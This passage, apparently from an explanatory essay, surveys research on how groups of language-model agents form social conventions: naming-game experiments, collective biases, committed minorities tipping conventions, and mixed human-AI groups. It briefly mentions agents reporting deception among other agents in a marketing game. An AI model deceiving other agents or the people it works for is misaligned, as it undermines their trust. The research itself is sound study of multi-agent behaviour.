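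An observer who sees a punishment in such a group can't conclude that the victim broke a rule, so the information that silly rules are supposed to provide would be unreliable. Ye and Steinhardt's most consistent remedy gives each agent a reputation based on its reports:

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

Here v is the number of reports that a checking program upheld, f is the number it rejected, and k sets the penalty for false reports. Every agent starts with a score of 2/3. With k = 3, an agent with three upheld and three rejected reports falls to 5/24, or about 0.21, and its later reports count for less. This method ranked first or second among five methods in 11 of 12 tests.

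None of the rules in these games were silly. A direct test would be to ban a harmless word in the marketing game and measure whether agents became better at reporting deception. The benefit from practice might be small, since a language model can already file a report. The benefit from information would require agents to be able to leave a group whose rules have stopped working, but in these games agents left only when the system removed them.

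## Conventions that groups of language models form

In the berry world and the marketing game, researchers wrote the rules and the agents learned to follow or enforce them. Agents can also settle on a rule that nobody wrote, if enough of them keep meeting. In *On the emergence of social conventions*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997) asked how little each agent needs to know for this to happen. They imagined factory robots that can join parts with either of two new attachments. Both work, but robots that have used different ones must convert their parts before joining them. The attachments appeared after the robots started work, so the designer could not have told the robots which to use.

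### Keeping what has paid best

In Shoham and Tennenholtz's model, two agents meet at random and each takes one of two actions. Both get 1 if the actions match and −1 if they don't. Each agent follows a rule called highest cumulative reward. It adds up what each action has earned it in its last m meetings, and switches when the other action has the higher total. Suppose an agent has taken action A five times, with two matches and three mismatches, and has never tried action B. A's total is −1 and B's is 0, so the agent switches to B.

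Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that if all the agents follow this rule and remember enough meetings, the probability that they have all settled on the same action approaches 1 as the number of meetings grows. Once they agree, they never change. The result holds whatever the agents do at first, and no agent needs to see the whole group or take orders from anyone. The process resembles the reinforcement that may have led walkers to prefer one side.

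Shoham and Tennenholtz showed that the number of meetings a group needs to agree on a convention grows at least as fast as n log n, where n is the number of agents, under any rule based only on an agent's own actions and payoffs. An agent that starts with a different action from the one the group settles on can't switch until it has met another agent. After about 230 random meetings in a group of 100, one agent on average still hasn't met anyone.

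A longer memory did not always help. In simulations with 100 agents that remembered everything, more than 85% of the agents agreed within 800 meetings in 3,010 of 4,000 trials. This rose to 3,298 trials when agents forgot their past payoffs each time they switched. Old payoffs can mislead an agent because the others have changed their behaviour since.

### The naming game

Shoham and Tennenholtz's rule does not depend on what the actions are called, so swapping the labels would swap the results. But a language model takes the labels as input and may respond to one differently from another.

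Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested language models in the naming game, a standard model of how a group comes to share a word. In their version, randomly paired agents each pick a name from a list of ten letters, shuffled for each agent. If the names match, both gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each agent's prompt lists what happened in its own last five meetings. The prompt doesn't mention a larger group, and the agent earns nothing extra if everyone agrees.

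The researchers tested three versions of Meta's Llama, along with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in groups of 24 copies of one model. Groups of every model came to agree on a single letter, and all but those of the oldest model, Llama 2, did so by about round 15. In later work the researchers define a round as as many meetings as the group has members, so 15 rounds would be 360 meetings, with each agent taking part in 30. Groups of 200 took a similar number of rounds to agree.

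*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) cites work by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia in which language models agreed on an arbitrary choice only when the group was below a certain size, and that size depended on the model.

### A preference that no single agent has

Some of the ten letters became the convention much more often than others, so they were not interchangeable. The favourites differed between models. Individual preferences explain part of this. When the list contained the whole alphabet, single agents overwhelmingly chose A, and so did the groups.

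Groups favoured some options even when single agents had no preference. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced one case in which Llama 3.1 agents chose between the letters Q and M. In its first meeting, an agent chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with no preference. After a match it nearly always kept its letter, and after a mismatch it nearly always switched. By the third meeting, the share choosing M had risen to 56.3%.

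The difference came from how the agents responded to mixed histories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters in that history swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing an agent with an empty memory would not reveal this asymmetry. Once M has a small lead, agents meet it more often, so the lead grows.

Larger groups settle more consistently on the same convention. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely each model was to choose either of two words after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate groups too large to run directly. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but as the group grew, the share of runs that ended with "African" rose from 63% to 100%. Individual Llama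 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

In the first section's simple model, chance decides which of two equally good conventions wins. But in a large enough group of identical language models, the winner can be predictable. Although the convention is still arbitrary, a company could find out in advance which word its agents will choose.

### Overturning a settled name

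Flint Ashery and colleagues next added committed agents, which always use a rival name regardless of their scores. The other agents keep adapting, and if there are enough committed agents, the whole group switches to the rival name.

A minority can do this because each agent it converts helps convert others. Suppose ordinary agents use whichever of two names most of their last five partners used. If 10% of the group is committed to the new name, about 1% of the others will have met three or more committed agents and will switch. The new name then settles at about 11% of all choices. If 25% is committed, about 10% of the others switch at first, which raises the new name's share to 33%. More agents then switch, and the share climbs to 40%, 49%, 61% and eventually 100%. The tipping point in this example is a committed share of about 16.5%.

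In experiments with people, Damon Centola and colleagues found in 2018 that a committed minority of about 25% could overturn an established name. Among language models, the share needed ranged from 2% with Llama 3, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67% with Llama 2. The name the models favoured was harder to overturn than its rival, and Llama 3.1 groups that started with the less favoured name abandoned it without any committed agents.

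Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, repeated the test with 12 open models small enough to run on one graphics card. Ten of them formed conventions. For seven models, Bin Tareaf could estimate the tipping share, meaning the share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention. None fell in the human range of 21% to 25%. Two models' conventions changed at 20%, and the other five needed 30% or more. With 24 agents, 20% is about five agents and 25% is six, so the two lowest were close to the human result. In two other models, the convention did not change even when 40% of the agents were committed to overturning it.

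The share of a group needed to change a convention can depend as much on the direction of the change as on the model. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that, for one pair of names, 3% of a DeepSeek group could switch the group from the first name to the second, but the reverse switch took more than 63%. A single threshold such as 25% is therefore a poor guide to how stable a convention among language models will be.

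### Are the models repeating what they have read?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the models may know the experiment from their training text. They showed 14 models the rules of the game and asked what it resembled. Most recognised a coordination game and said that the best move after a match was to repeat the name. The agents could therefore be reproducing a textbook result. Barrie and Törnberg also argue that agreement follows trivially from the rules of the simulation, which they say favour the last name that matched.

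Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli argue in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the textbook advice would not produce agreement across a group. When they questioned the models, every one described the game as having a single partner. Sticking to the first name that matches makes sense with one partner, but in a group it would leave different pairs stuck on different names. The advice also doesn't explain why a group would abandon a name that was working.

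The reply is convincing about how agreement spreads, but training text could still influence which name wins. In Bin Tareaf's study, five models matched in all of their first 20 meetings, always on the first name in a list that every agent saw in the same order. When each agent got its own shuffled list, those models still settled on the same name, but took 75 to 129 meetings, compared with 50 before. The name apparently stood out to all the copies, as Grand Central Station did to Schelling's New Yorkers.

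In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that groups also agree without a reward, which addresses another objection, that researchers had rewarded the agents for agreeing. They told the agents that players repeatedly choose a label for the same thing, but did not mention a reward or an aim of agreeing, and gave no information about the other agents. Each agent saw the last 20 labels it had heard, all meaningless five-letter strings. The groups agreed because the models tend to repeat whatever is most common in their recent memory.

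So agents can agree without rewards. Agents that agree only because they repeat what they have heard share a habit, which an outsider can rely on as long as it lasts. But the habit isn't a convention under Lewis's definition, which requires that everyone wants the others to conform.

The lack of physical stakes is harder to correct for. A mismatch in these games only lowers a number in a prompt, so a group can spend many rounds divided between two names. Drivers could not safely stay divided between two sides of the road, which is why Sweden switched sides on a single day. The results probably apply better to programs that have to agree on a word or a file format than to vehicles.

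### A fleet as a committed minority

A fleet of identical machines could act like a group of committed agents. Cars running the same version of a program react alike, and unless the program learns as it drives, a few awkward encounters won't change how they behave. The company can also change this behaviour in every car at once with an update.

The fleet's share of encounters matters more than its share of vehicles. If 5% of a city's cars belong to one fleet and each is on the road five times as long as an ordinary car, the fleet makes up 25 / (25 + 95), or about 21%, of the traffic. That is close to the tipping share found among people in a naming game, but no experiment has established one for traffic.

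A company also has more to lose than a committed agent in an experiment. If it insisted on driving on the wrong side of the road, it would cause crashes, but it might be able to change a custom where a mismatch mostly wastes time, such as who goes first through a gap.

Language models that learn from each conversation are less stubborn than such a fleet, but some still influence a group more than others. Minegishi and colleagues mixed 12 agents from a larger model with 12 from a smaller one in the same family, each starting with its own label. The larger model's label won in 67% to 83% of trials, depending on the family. The researchers describe this with replicator dynamics in which each label's share x_k has a weight w_k:

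dx_k/dτ = x_k (w_k x_k − Σ w_l x_l²)

The sum runs over all the labels, and τ is time. The estimated weight is 3.44 for Google's largest Gemma 4 model and 2.52 for the smallest. If those two models' labels are the only ones, the larger model's label grows once its share exceeds 2.52 / (3.44 + 2.52), or about 42%, so it can take over even when it starts in the minority.

### Groups of people and machines

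People and language models can each form conventions among themselves but still struggle to form them with each other. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs take turns describing abstract figures for a partner to pick out of a grid. Over five rounds, pairs of people improved from 81% to 93% correct and cut their descriptions from 20 words to six. Pairs of GPT-5 agents improved from 56% to 99%, but their descriptions were still 56 words long. Mixed pairs started at 54% and reached only about 70%. People mostly compared the figures to things such as a skater, while GPT-5 relied much more on geometry. Telling GPT-5 to write short, human-like descriptions helped mixed pairs, but they still did worse than pairs of people.

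In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a similar task with groups of 24. For 40 rounds, random pairs described the same abstract shape, then saw each other's descriptions and a similarity score. The table shows how similar the whole group's descriptions were at the end, where 1 means identical in meaning.

| AI agents in the group | Final similarity |
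|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 0.73 |

With three agents, the group agreed slightly better than an all-human group, and it settled on the kind of description people use, such as a sitting rabbit. With 18 agents, it settled on a description in terms of triangles and squares. With numbers in between, neither the people nor the agents fully adapted to the other. From eight agents upwards, people moved towards the agents' descriptions more than the agents moved towards theirs. The agents had an advantage because they started with similar descriptions and changed them less from round to round.

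A fleet-sized minority of eight agents therefore did more to disrupt the group's agreement than to take control of it. When the researchers told the eight agents to stick more firmly to their own descriptions, final similarity fell by another 10%, although the agents gained more influence over the ideas in the descriptions. The figures suggest that the researchers tested only one group for each number of agents, so some of the differences could be due to the people in each group. The agents were also less rigid than committed agents, and 40 rounds may have been too few for them to take over.

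In the groups with up to 12 agents, people were less willing to adopt a description if they thought its author was an AI. In the group with 18, they were more willing, but they agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three agents did.
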